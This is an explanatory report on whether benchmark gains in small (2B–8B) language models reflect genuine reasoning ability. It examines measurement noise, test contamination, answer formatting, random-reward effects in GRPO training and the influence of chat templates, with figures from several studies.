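# Do gains on reasoning benchmarks show real capability in small language models (2B to 8B parameters)?

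## What a higher score on a reasoning benchmark can mean

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. In this report, small models have about 2 to 8 billion parameters, few enough to run on a single graphics card, while the largest models have hundreds of billions. A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of questions, usually in mathematics, with known answers, so a program can grade the model's responses.

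Researchers once expected small models to keep scoring low on reasoning benchmarks. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) extrapolated that a model fine-tuned on the paper's training set would need about 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K, a set of school word problems. *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% with models of 1.3 billion parameters. For the harder MATH benchmark, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) estimated that a model would need around 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported more than 50% with 7 billion. Changes in training made these higher scores possible, but researchers disagree about what the models gained from that training.

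In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model, further on a single mathematics problem. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on only one other problem, about wind pressure on a sail, produced a gain of roughly 30 points or more. The model is just below the 2B to 8B parameter range, but training on one problem also produced substantial gains in two models within it, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

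One interpretation is that the model's reasoning improved. Training on the sail problem, an algebra problem, raised scores in every subject area of MATH-500, and the problem behind the 73.6% also raised the model's score on ARC-Easy, which is not a mathematics test, from 48.0% to 55.8%. Another interpretation is that the model already had the ability before training. It already carried out every step of the sail problem except the final cube root with high probability, and 57.8% of its sampled answers were 12.7 or 12.70, closer to the true value of 12.699 than the 12.8 in the answer key. A problem that the model could nearly solve is unlikely to have taught it geometry and number theory. Wang and colleagues write that the training "incentivizes" reasoning, but they also find that with some training problems the gain may come mainly from repaired answer formatting.

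### How developers train the models

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces the base model. Many developers end pretraining with mid-training, a stage that uses selected material such as mathematics and code. Shao and colleagues went further and trained an existing 7-billion-parameter code model on another 500 billion tokens, more than half of them from mathematical web pages. Their base model scored 36.2% on the MATH benchmark.

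Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate worked solutions token by token. People sometimes write these solutions, as they did for GSM8K. If a stronger model writes them, the procedure is called distillation.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on answers it writes itself, so it needs no solutions to imitate. A program compares each final answer with the key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then raises the probability of the text that led to a reward. The program doesn't check the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning.

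A common algorithm for RLVR is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Shao and colleagues introduced. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often eight. Each reward R becomes an "advantage", which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines as

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If two of the eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25, and each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A further term usually keeps the model close to its starting point. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same prompt. A question therefore contributes no reward signal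 if all eight answers fail or all eight succeed, so GRPO learns from questions that the model already solves some of the time. This is a reason to suspect that it mostly makes existing ability more reliable, though success on these questions could still help the model solve harder ones later in training.

### The benchmarks, from easy to hard

GSM8K contains 8,500 grade-school word problems, of which about 1,000 form the test set. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and the answer is a number. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The answer is the number of cookies each person gets, which is 4 × 24 / 16 = 6.

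MATH has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, with 5,000 set aside for testing. The model must put its final answer in a marked box, and a program checks it against the key, accepting equivalent ways of writing the same number. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the problems to a few university students and former contestants. A student who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) got 90%. Most work on small models uses MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems picked uniformly at random for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023).

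The next benchmarks come from contests run by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA). The AMC 10 and AMC 12 each have 25 multiple-choice questions, according to MAA (2025), while the AMC 2023 benchmark has 40. Top scorers go on to the AIME, which MAA describes as much more difficult. The AIME has 15 questions, each with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999. Two versions appear each year, so "AIME 2024" means 30 questions.

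The February round of HMMT, a tournament for high-school students, also provides 30 questions, ten from each of three individual tests. Each answer is a single value. HMMT's *Testing Information* places the difficulty between the middle of the AIME and national olympiads.

IMO-AnswerBench is the hardest of the set. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, chose 400 olympiad problems with short answers and altered them so that a model could not simply recall a published solution. A language model does the marking, and it agreed with human markers on 98.9% of 800 solutions. One problem began in the Austrian olympiad of 2017, which asked for the maximum of x + y + z over positive numbers with 16xyz = (x + y)²(x + z)². In the altered version a, b and c are the sides of a triangle with

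a²b² = 2(a + b − c)(b + c − a)(c + a − b),

and the task is to maximise a + b + c. The substitution x = a + b − c, y = b + c − a, z = c + a − b turns one form into the other, apart from a factor of 2 on one side. That factor moves the answer from 4 to 8, so a model that recognised the source and repeated the old answer would be wrong.

Scores on all these tests also depend on how many attempts the model gets. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, and careful evaluators average it over many samples. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The two can differ widely, since a model that gets a question right one time in ten will almost certainly get it right at least once in 64 attempts. A third measure, majority voting, scores the most common of k answers. With 64 samples, it raised the MATH score of Shao and colleagues' final model from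 51.7% to 60.9% without further training.

### Six readings of a gain

A small model's higher score after fine-tuning has at least six possible explanations. They differ in the results to expect from rerunning the same test, testing the model on new questions of the same kind, testing it on a control benchmark (a second test of the same skill), or giving the base model many attempts.

| Reading | Same test, run again | New questions of the same kind | Control benchmark | Base model, many attempts |
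|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement noise | Gain shrinks or vanishes | No gain | No gain | No lasting difference between the two models |
| Recalled test items | Gain stays | Gain vanishes | Gain vanishes, unless that test leaked too | Succeeds if the items were in pretraining, fails if only fine-tuning contained them |
| Shallow generalization | Gain stays | Gain stays | Gain vanishes or shrinks sharply | Could go either way |
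| Learned answer format | Gain stays | Gain stays | Gain stays only where marking demands the same format | Catches up after a few attempts, or at once under lenient marking |
| Elicitation | Gain stays | Gain stays | Gain stays where the base model had the ability | Catches up |
| New skill | Gain stays | Gain stays | Gain stays | Still fails on the questions newly solved |

Noise matters most on short contests. On a 30-question test, each question is worth 3.3 points. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that random seeds and sampling settings alone shift AIME scores by 3 to 5 points in either direction. Scores also vary with the choice of questions. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on newly held contests, treats each answer as a coin toss with success rate p and computes the variance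 of the score as p(1 − p)/N for N answers. If a model answers each question once and is right half the time, the 95% interval is about ±18 points on 30 questions and ±4 on 500. Noise could explain many reported AIME gains, but it can't explain the 37.6 points that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained on MATH-500 after training on one problem.

Recall is harder to rule out, because it raises the score again on every rerun. Developers try to prevent it by filtering their data. Shao and colleagues removed any text segment that shared a ten-word string with a benchmark, but this kind of filter misses the same problem in different words. Testing on new questions is a better check. *MathArena* compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 contests, using human results to correct for any change in difficulty, and found that most models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than expected. The excess was much smaller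 on HMMT, a less prominent contest. Most of those models had more than 8 billion parameters, so the excess may be a different size in small ones. Even a new contest can include problems similar to ones already online. The same project found this for 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, mostly easier ones.

A gain can also come from recall when the fine-tuning data contain no test questions. If the pretraining data contained them, later training on other material may make the model recall the answers more reliably. The base model would then answer correctly if given many attempts, but the same would be true if fine-tuning had elicited an ability the model already had. Only new questions could distinguish recall from elicitation.

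Shallow generalization is a gain that extends to unseen questions from the same benchmark but not beyond it. *TinyGSM* shows how this could happen. Its training data came from prompting a language model to write ten problems similar to a given grade-school problem, each with a solution written as a Python program. A model trained on a great many of these may well do better on GSM8K questions it has never seen. The 81.5% is a real score on such questions, but it doesn't show how the same model would do on word problems of another style. GSM8K was designed to make this kind of fit less rewarding by avoiding problems built from a shared template.

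Answer format can change a score a lot because the marking is mechanical. On MATH, a correct answer outside the required box counts as wrong. Base models have not been trained to follow such instructions, so part of their low starting score may reflect poor formatting, which almost any fine-tuning would fix. Wang and colleagues found some evidence for this. When they removed the reward and trained only with a term that encourages varied output, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B still gained 27.4 points on MATH-500. This training gave no signal about right and wrong, so it cannot have taught the model which solutions are correct. A fair test of this explanation would require marking the base model leniently, or showing it the required format in the prompt, before measuring any gain.

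People usually argue about two readings, elicitation and new skill, which predict nearly the same thing in three of the four columns. Tu and colleagues describe the dispute as one between sharpening, where training improves selection among solutions the base model could already produce, and broadening, where training adds solutions it could not produce. They cite studies on both sides. Cobbe and colleagues found an early sign of sharpening when they fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 100 passes through the data. The share of problems solved in one guess kept rising, but the share solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes and then fell, so the model had become more consistent and less varied. They used supervised fine-tuning, so their result does not settle what RLVR does.

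Tu and colleagues criticise reports that give the trained model many attempts and the base model only one or a few, because the extra attempts alone will produce a gap in scores. With many attempts, a model can also get the right answer by luck. An AIME answer is one of a thousand integers, so a thousand random guesses would include it about 63% of the time.

The 37.6-point gain may come partly from format, partly from elicitation and partly from recall of MATH-500 questions. A single pair of before-and-after scores is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

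### How far a gain carries

Genuine capability is a matter of how far a gain extends beyond the questions used to measure it. A gain limited to 500 particular questions is of no use to someone with a different question. A gain that extends to new problems of the same type is somewhat useful, and one that survives rewording, a change of contest or a change of subject is more useful. In a modest example from Shao and colleagues, reinforcement learning on English data alone raised a model's score on MATH from 46.8% to 51.7% and on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark, from 84.6% to 88.8%. The gain extended to another language, but only within school and competition mathematics.

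Popular benchmarks are often similar to each other. MATH draws on old AMC and AIME contests. *MathArena* found that AIME, HMMT and a similar Stanford tournament ranked models almost identically, with rank correlations above 97%. A gain on AIME that reappears on a new HMMT is therefore good evidence against recall, but it is weak evidence of improvement on problems outside short-answer contests.

Whether elicitation counts as a gain in real capability depends on the question. A user cares whether the model's first answer is right, so a rise from 36.0% to 73.6% would be a real improvement if it held on new problems, even if every correct solution had already been within the base model's reach. Someone asking what the fine-tuning taught the model would count the same result as little or nothing. For a developer deciding where to focus, elicitation would mean that the ability came from pretraining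 and that more fine-tuning of the same kind will run out of existing ability to draw out.

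## Gains on AIME 2024 measured again

Measurement noise is the easiest of the six readings to test, because it only requires running the same models on the same questions more times. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) did this with published models, most of them with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. Many of the reported gains on AIME 2024 from reinforcement learning shrank or disappeared, while gains from supervised fine-tuning mostly remained.

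### What 30 questions can resolve

Suppose a model's true success rate on AIME questions, each worth 3.3 points, is 30%. The standard error of a single run, roughly the typical distance between the measured score and the true rate, is then

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 30) ≈ 0.084,

or 8.4 points. A comparison of two models contains the errors of both runs, so for two independent runs the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 30), or about 11.8 points. Two equally able models would differ by more than that in about one comparison out of three.

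Two kinds of chance enter this figure. A model samples its answers, so it may solve a question in one run and miss it in the next, and the organisers could have set 30 other questions. If p is the model's success rate on a particular question, the variance of a score averaged over N runs is

(average of p(1 − p) / N + variance of p between questions) / 30.

Averaging more runs reduces the error from variation between runs but not the error from the choice of questions. The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B roughly show the size of each. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this model by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on solutions from its large reasoning model R1. It averaged 28.7% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. At that accuracy, the full standard error of one run is 8.3 points, which leaves about 6.7 points for the choice of questions. Averaging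 ten runs cuts the between-run error from 4.8 to 1.5 points, but the total only falls from 8.3 to about 6.9.

Comparing two models on the same questions helps because a hard contest lowers both scores. But training may still help a lot on some questions and not at all on others. If the gain averages 5 points with a standard deviation of 20 points between questions, an estimate of the average gain from 30 questions has a standard error of 20/√30, or about 3.7 points, no matter how many times each model answers.

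Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, derive an exact expression for the part of the error that comes from sampling answers. For M questions with N answers each, marked right or wrong, and no prior information about the model, the variance is

Σ m(1 − m) / (M²(N + 3)), with m = (c + 1)/(N + 2),

where c is the number of correct answers to a question and the sum runs over all questions. This goes to zero as N grows, because it treats the M questions as the whole target. It can establish that one model beats another on AIME 2024, but not that it would do so on a different contest. To compare two models, Hariri and colleagues divide the gap between their scores by the square root of their summed variances. A result of 1.645 means 95% confidence that the order is right. They also propose a stricter rule, which is to declare no winner while the two models' intervals overlap.

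In their experiment with 11 models, the ranking on HMMT 2025 took an average of 44 runs to settle into the order that 80 runs gave, and the ranking on a Brown University contest took 27. They also warn that the usual normal approximation often understates the uncertainty on small tests. In an extreme case, Hochlehnert and colleagues report a score of 0.0 ± 0.0 on AIME 2024 for the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The spread is zero because none of the ten runs produced a correct answer, but the true rate could still be above zero.

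### How far the test conditions move a score

Hochlehnert and colleagues first ran nine models, six with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 7 billion, using 20 random seeds for each. A seed fixes the random choices made in sampling. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds, with the largest on AIME 2024. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because independent answers to 30 fixed questions cannot give a standard deviation above 9.1 points. In their later results with ten seeds, most standard deviations on AIME 2024 are between 2 and 7 points.

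Decoding settings also affected scores. Temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely next token, and varying it from 0 to 1 changed average scores by up to 15 points. Top-p limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p, and varying it changed scores by up to 8 points. Higher temperatures tended to give better peak scores but less stable ones. A low limit on answer length also lowered scores, because it cut models off before they reached an answer.

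Running the same tests on five computing clusters also gave different scores, up to 8 points apart for a 1.5B model and 6 points apart for a 7B model. Small differences in how the hardware and software do arithmetic can change one token, and the rest of the solution may then change too. Some of this spread could be seed noise. A ten-run average for a model of this kind has a standard error of about 2 points, so even on identical machines the highest and lowest of five such averages would typically be 4 or 5 points apart.

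Two evaluation programs, lighteval and evalchemy, both gave 26.6% for DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model. For s1.1-7B, a model fine-tuned on solutions from R1, lighteval gave 22.2% and evalchemy gave 17.7%. Each score is an average over only three seeds, so the 4.5-point gap is uncertain.

Averaging over seeds does not correct for a setting that shifts the expected score. If a developer tests the trained model at a favourable temperature and copies the baseline score from a paper that used a worse one, the reported gain will include that advantage however many runs are averaged. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore recommend tuning the settings for each model, keeping them fixed across benchmarks, and using at least ten seeds on small benchmarks.

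### Which gains survived

They then tested a larger group of models with one evaluation program and one type of machine. Developers had made several of the 1.5B models by training DeepSeek's distilled model further with reinforcement learning. The table leaves out two of these models that were trained mainly to control answer length. The last column is calculated from the standard deviations between runs and does not include the uncertainty from having only these 30 questions.

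| Model (1.5B) | AIME 2024, mean of ten runs | Gain over the distilled model | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 28.7 | – | – |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 8.3 | 2.6 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but almost no gain remains on AIME 2024 in the new measurements. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly. They also point out that all the improvements lie within the range of the distilled model's single runs. That range is useful for judging a single-run score, but a ten-run mean is about three times as precise.

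Under the stricter rule of Hariri and colleagues, the 95% intervals for DeepScaleR and FastCuRL lie entirely above the distilled model's, while STILL-3's just overlaps it. FastCuRL also scored slightly higher than DeepScaleR on AMC 2023, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. It received a weaker verdict largely because it gained 4.7 points on AIME 2025, while DeepScaleR gained 8.0. There is little evidence for judging the two differently. At 7B, Light-R1 scored 53.0% on AIME 2024, against 52.3% for the distilled model it started from.

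Reinforcement learning raised scores more for models that had not already been trained on R1's solutions. The base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% on MATH-500, and three versions of it trained with reinforcement learning scored 76.5% (LIMR), 76.9% (SimpleRL-Zoo) and 79.4% (Oat-Zero). With 500 questions, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 3 points even if each model is run only once, so noise cannot explain gains of 12 to 15 points. LIMR and Oat-Zero also gained 10.0 and 7.3 points on AIME 2024, though neither improved noticeably on AIME 2025.

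Hochlehnert and colleagues add that Qwen's own instruction-tuned models usually did better than these reinforcement-learning versions. But the ranking depends on the test. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B had the highest MATH-500 score of the group, 82.9%, but scored 15.7% on AIME 2024, below the other three and the base model. Hochlehnert and colleagues name one exception, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, which its developers trained from the general base model Qwen2.5-7B. It beat the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B by 83.9% to 77.1% on MATH-500 and by 19.7% to 12.3% on AIME 2024, but scored 3.3 points lower on Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions.

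### Why supervised fine-tuning held up better

Training the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on R1's solutions to produce OpenThinker-7B raised the AIME 2024 score from 12.3% to 30.5%. This 18.2-point gain is more than eight times its standard error from seed variation. Scores also rose on all the other benchmarks, including MATH-500 (from 77.1% to 88.3%) and AIME 2025 (from 7.3% to 26.0%). Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute the gains to the maturity of the method and its large datasets.

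The comparison with reinforcement learning is uneven because only the supervised models learned from a far stronger model's solutions at this stage. The starting points also differ, since the 1.5B models in the table started from an already distilled model. DeepSeek's fine-tuning had raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 11.3% to 28.7% on AIME 2024, although part of that gain may come from the answer limit, which was eight times as long for the distilled model. Distillation produced large gains and further reinforcement learning usually added little, but these results don't show which method would do better from the same starting point with equally rich data.

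Supervised fine-tuning can also fit particular benchmarks. OpenThinker2-7B reached 53.0% on AIME 2024, but it did worse than its predecessor, OpenThinker-7B, on MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench, for which its developers had not published scores. On MATH-500, it scored 81.6%, compared with 88.3% for OpenThinker-7B. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that the developers' selection of training data favoured the benchmarks they reported.

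### Gains that begin with a low baseline

A gain also depends on how well the developer measured the model before training. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem and reported that its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 51.7%. If the second baseline is more accurate, nearly 16 of the 37.6 points came from how the first study tested the untrained model. A strict answer parser, an unsuitable temperature or a prompt template that the base model handles badly could each lower the baseline score, and a developer can fix all of them without training.

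The higher baseline is the average of three runs with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. Random sampling of 500 independent answers should produce a standard deviation of at most 2.2 points, so something else in the test probably varied between runs, perhaps the model's answer format. Even so, the gap between the two baselines is about five times the standard error of that average.

Subtracting 51.7 from 73.6 does not reliably give the true gain, though, because the two scores come from different setups. The setup that raised the base model's score might also have raised the trained model's. If it raised both equally, the gain would be unchanged. Measuring the gain properly requires testing the model before and after training in the same setup. Hochlehnert and colleagues did this for Oat-Zero-1.5B, another model trained from the same base with reinforcement learning. It scored 73.5%, a gain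 of 21.8 points. A low baseline can therefore greatly inflate a gain without accounting for all of it.

### Matched sampling budgets

Tu and colleagues repeated the published tests of several models with the same answer checker and matched decoding budgets, and averaged 32 runs. Three of these models also appear in the work of Hochlehnert and colleagues.

| Model (1.5B) | AIME 2024 score as first reported | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
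|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

The two new measurements are within about 3 points of each other, and both are well below the originally reported scores. For Open-RS3, the original score was about 16 points higher than the average that Tu and colleagues measured. This gap is more than three times the standard deviation between runs, so a single lucky run is unlikely to explain it. A different setup, or picking the best result from many runs or checkpoints, is a more likely explanation.

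Among larger models, Polaris-7B's score fell from a reported 72.6% to 66.5%, while DAPO-Qwen-32B's rose from 50.0% to 51.6%. The reported score was higher than the new one for six of seven models on AIME 2024, but in only two of seven comparisons on other benchmarks. Fourteen comparisons is a small sample, but one would expect this pattern if developers chose checkpoints or settings by their AIME 2024 scores.

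Tu and colleagues caution that some original reports used other metrics or sampling budgets, so the gaps do not measure noise alone. The comparison also covers only the scores after training. A lower final score does not necessarily mean a smaller gain, since the original baseline may also have been too high.

Whether a model shows a gain can depend on the number of attempts per question. When Hochlehnert and colleagues gave DeepScaleR and the distilled model one attempt per question, DeepScaleR led by 9.0 points on AIME 2024. Its lead fell to 0.6 points with five attempts and 0.2 with ten. In contrast, s1.1-7B's lead over the instruction-tuned model it started from grew from 5.7 points with one attempt to 13.5 with ten. Tu and colleagues therefore ask developers to plot accuracy against the number of attempts for both models, under the same decoding settings.

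They also ask for at least three seeds, which is a weak requirement for AIME. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, the difference between two models has a standard error of 4.1 points with three runs per model and 2.2 points with ten.

### Seed checks in a 2026 study

Some recent work includes such checks. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied a method that trains a model on text it has written itself. The model learns to match the next-token predictions of a frozen copy of itself that sees the reference solution. They tested on four 30-question contests (AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026, and HMMT February 2025), with eight answers per question. For two models, they repeated the main experiments with three training seeds and three evaluation seeds.

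Before any self-distillation, Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9% on AIME 2024 in three runs that differed only in the evaluation seed. Averaged over all four contests, the same runs scored 34.0%, 35.1% and 35.3%. Adding contests narrowed the spread from 4.6 points to 1.3 and made the score less dependent on one set of questions.

Training also adds randomness. Three training runs with the same recipe but different seeds produced models that scored 45.8%, 49.2% and 41.7% on AIME 2024. Compared with the 43.8% baseline, the second model gained about 5 points and the third lost about 2. Across the four contests, the three models scored 35.3%, 35.9% and 34.6%. All three scores are above the baseline's lowest measurement of 34.0%, but the third is below its highest. Developers can measure this variation only by repeating the training, because extra answers from a single trained model don't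 reveal it.

Temperature could also determine whether a small effect was a gain or a loss. Self-distillation raised Qwen3-1.7B's four-contest average by 1.4 points at temperature 0.6 but lowered it by 1.5 at temperature 1.0. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the same change in temperature turned a gain of 1.4 points into a loss of 3.9. Raising the temperature without training improved Qwen3-1.7B's score by 4.2 points, about three times the gain from self-distillation at temperature 0.6.

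Some small effects were consistent across seeds. A version of the method that trained on only the first 256 tokens of each answer raised Qwen3-1.7B above its baseline by 1.4 to 5.2 points with every seed Li and colleagues tried. In OLMo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, the version with 1,024 tokens lowered the average by roughly 3 to 5 points with every seed. This consistency makes the results more credible than their size alone would, at least for these four contests.

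In the study, supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions also raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score across the four contests from 7.3% to 34.7%, a gain of 27.4 points. This is far too large to be noise, since the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points even if each model had answered each of the 120 questions only once. Better formatting doesn't explain the gain either, because the share of responses with a boxed answer rose only from 87% to 89%.

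When Li and colleagues then applied self-distillation to the fine-tuned model, its score fell to 2.0%. The drop is too large to be noise, but much of it may be due to formatting, since only 3% of the responses still contained a boxed answer. The average response length also more than doubled, to about 33,000 tokens.

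## Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500: recalled questions and random rewards

The gains of Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500 are too big to be noise, so they need another explanation. Some of the most useful evidence comes from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random or wrong rewards and still raised its MATH-500 score by 21 to 24 points.

### Gains under five rewards

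All the runs used GRPO on the same math problems, with 16 answers per question. Only the reward rule changed. Alibaba's model started at 49.4%.

| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | it matches the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the most common of 64 answers sampled before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matches a most common answer that was wrong | 24.1 |
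| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains a filled-in answer box | 13.8 |

The incorrect reward may carry some information, while the random reward carries none. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones, so the incorrect reward often goes to largely sound work. When they trained the same model on a single problem, following Wang and colleagues, it gained 26.0 points. That is less than 5 points more than it gained with the random reward, so a similar effect may explain much of the one-problem result.

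The same rewards helped other models much less. The incorrect reward also improved Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, but the random, format and incorrect rewards generally left scores little changed or lower for Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2 models. Shao and colleagues attribute this to differences in pretraining.

The results also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, the random reward raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 10.2 points and the correct reward by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which the organisers wrote after Alibaba released the model, the correct reward did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

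### How a random reward can change a model

GRPO measures each answer's advantage relative to its group, so when rewards are random, the penalised answers are correct as often as the rewarded ones. Random rewards therefore don't favour correct answers, even if most of the rewarded answers are correct. Averaged over many random rewards, the advantage of any answer is zero, so training should have no net effect.

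Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. GRPO makes several updates from each batch. For every token it tracks the ratio

r = probability now / probability when the model wrote the answer.

With the usual setting of 0.2, a token in a rewarded answer stops receiving upward pushes once r exceeds 1.2. A token in a penalised answer stops receiving downward pushes once r falls below 0.8. Pushes in the opposite direction continue in both cases. If the rewards are random, the average push on a token is therefore

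- upward if r is below 0.8, because only the upward pushes remain,
- zero if r is between 0.8 and 1.2, because the two kinds cancel,
- downward if r is above 1.2, because only the downward pushes remain.

This pull back towards the old probability affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. If a token had a probability of 0.85, its upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the downward pull never acts on it. A token with a probability of 0.02 has a limit of 0.024, which a small update can cross. Shao and colleagues argue that, over many updates, the likely tokens gain probability and the unlikely ones do not, so the model increasingly writes what it already tended to write.

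They tested this by removing clipping. With clipping, the average probability of the model's tokens rose during random-reward training, and so did its score. Without it, the average probability barely changed and scores did not improve reliably, although some runs reached high scores by chance. They also varied the share of answers rewarded at random. Rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of answers eventually produced gains of 15 to 20 points, while rewarding none had no effect, as expected.

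In the first version of the paper, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work. In the abstract of the February 2026 revision, they name clipping as the explanation and say that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias without using a language model. In a simple game of repeated choices, GRPO drifted towards the options that were more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, did not. When they trained language models with random rewards, simpler algorithms left reasoning scores flat, while GRPO and its predecessor PPO moved them considerably. The scores sometimes rose and sometimes fell, since strengthening a model's habits helps only if those habits lead to correct answers.

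### Writing Python without running it

Shao and colleagues found one such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was writing Python code in its answers. Before any further training, 65.0% of its MATH-500 answers contained Python, though it could not run code. When asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, generated the output itself (10.816653826391969), and gave the correct answer, 3√13. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% of the time when they did not.

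Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to 95.6%. Averaged over the different rewards, 58.3% of the gain came from questions on which the model had switched from ordinary language to code. With the correct reward, the use of code rose at first and then fell, and after 150 steps only 237 of the 500 answers contained it, compared with 410 under the random reward. The model's reasoning in ordinary language had become more accurate, which switching between language and code would not by itself explain.

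Shao and colleagues also tested whether writing code causes the gain or is only correlated with it. Making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the untrained model's score from 49.4% to 64.4% but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. In another experiment, they withheld the reward from any answer that contained Python. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as expected, but the incorrect reward raised its MATH-500 score as much as before, so other habits must matter too. One candidate is avoiding repetition, since rewarding answers that did not repeat themselves also raised the scores of Qwen2.5-Math models.

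### What the chat template costs the base model

Developers usually wrap a question in a chat template, which is fixed text that marks the user's and model's turns and often includes instructions. Base models have had little or no training with such templates. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of template affects two Qwen2.5-Math base models on MATH-500.

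| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Template used to train DeepSeek's R1-Zero | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen's own mathematics template | 33.0 | 50.6 |
| Four worked examples before the question | 50.4 | 61.6 |
| The question alone | 61.8 | 69.0 |

Both models did best with no template. Most base models tend to continue a question instead of answering it, but the Qwen2.5 models answered every question given without a template. Liu and colleagues note that Alibaba included question-and-answer data in pretraining. They suggest that the models were trained on questions joined directly to their answers, so a bare question most closely matches the training data and adding a template disrupts performance.

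Training with a random reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score with the template from 49.4% to about 70.8%. Without the template, the untrained model scores 69.0%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 72.2% for the same setup. Wu and colleagues therefore interpret much of the apparent gain as adaptation to the template. The same applies to the 1.5B model that Wang and colleagues trained on one problem. Liu and colleagues found that dropping the template raised that model's untrained score by 28.8 points, about three quarters of the gain that Wang and colleagues reported.

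Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method credited with better reasoning should at least beat worked examples in the prompt, which need no training. On these figures, random rewards meet that standard, scoring 70.8% against 61.6% for worked examples, but they do not clearly beat prompting with the question alone. Correct rewards do, at 78.5%.

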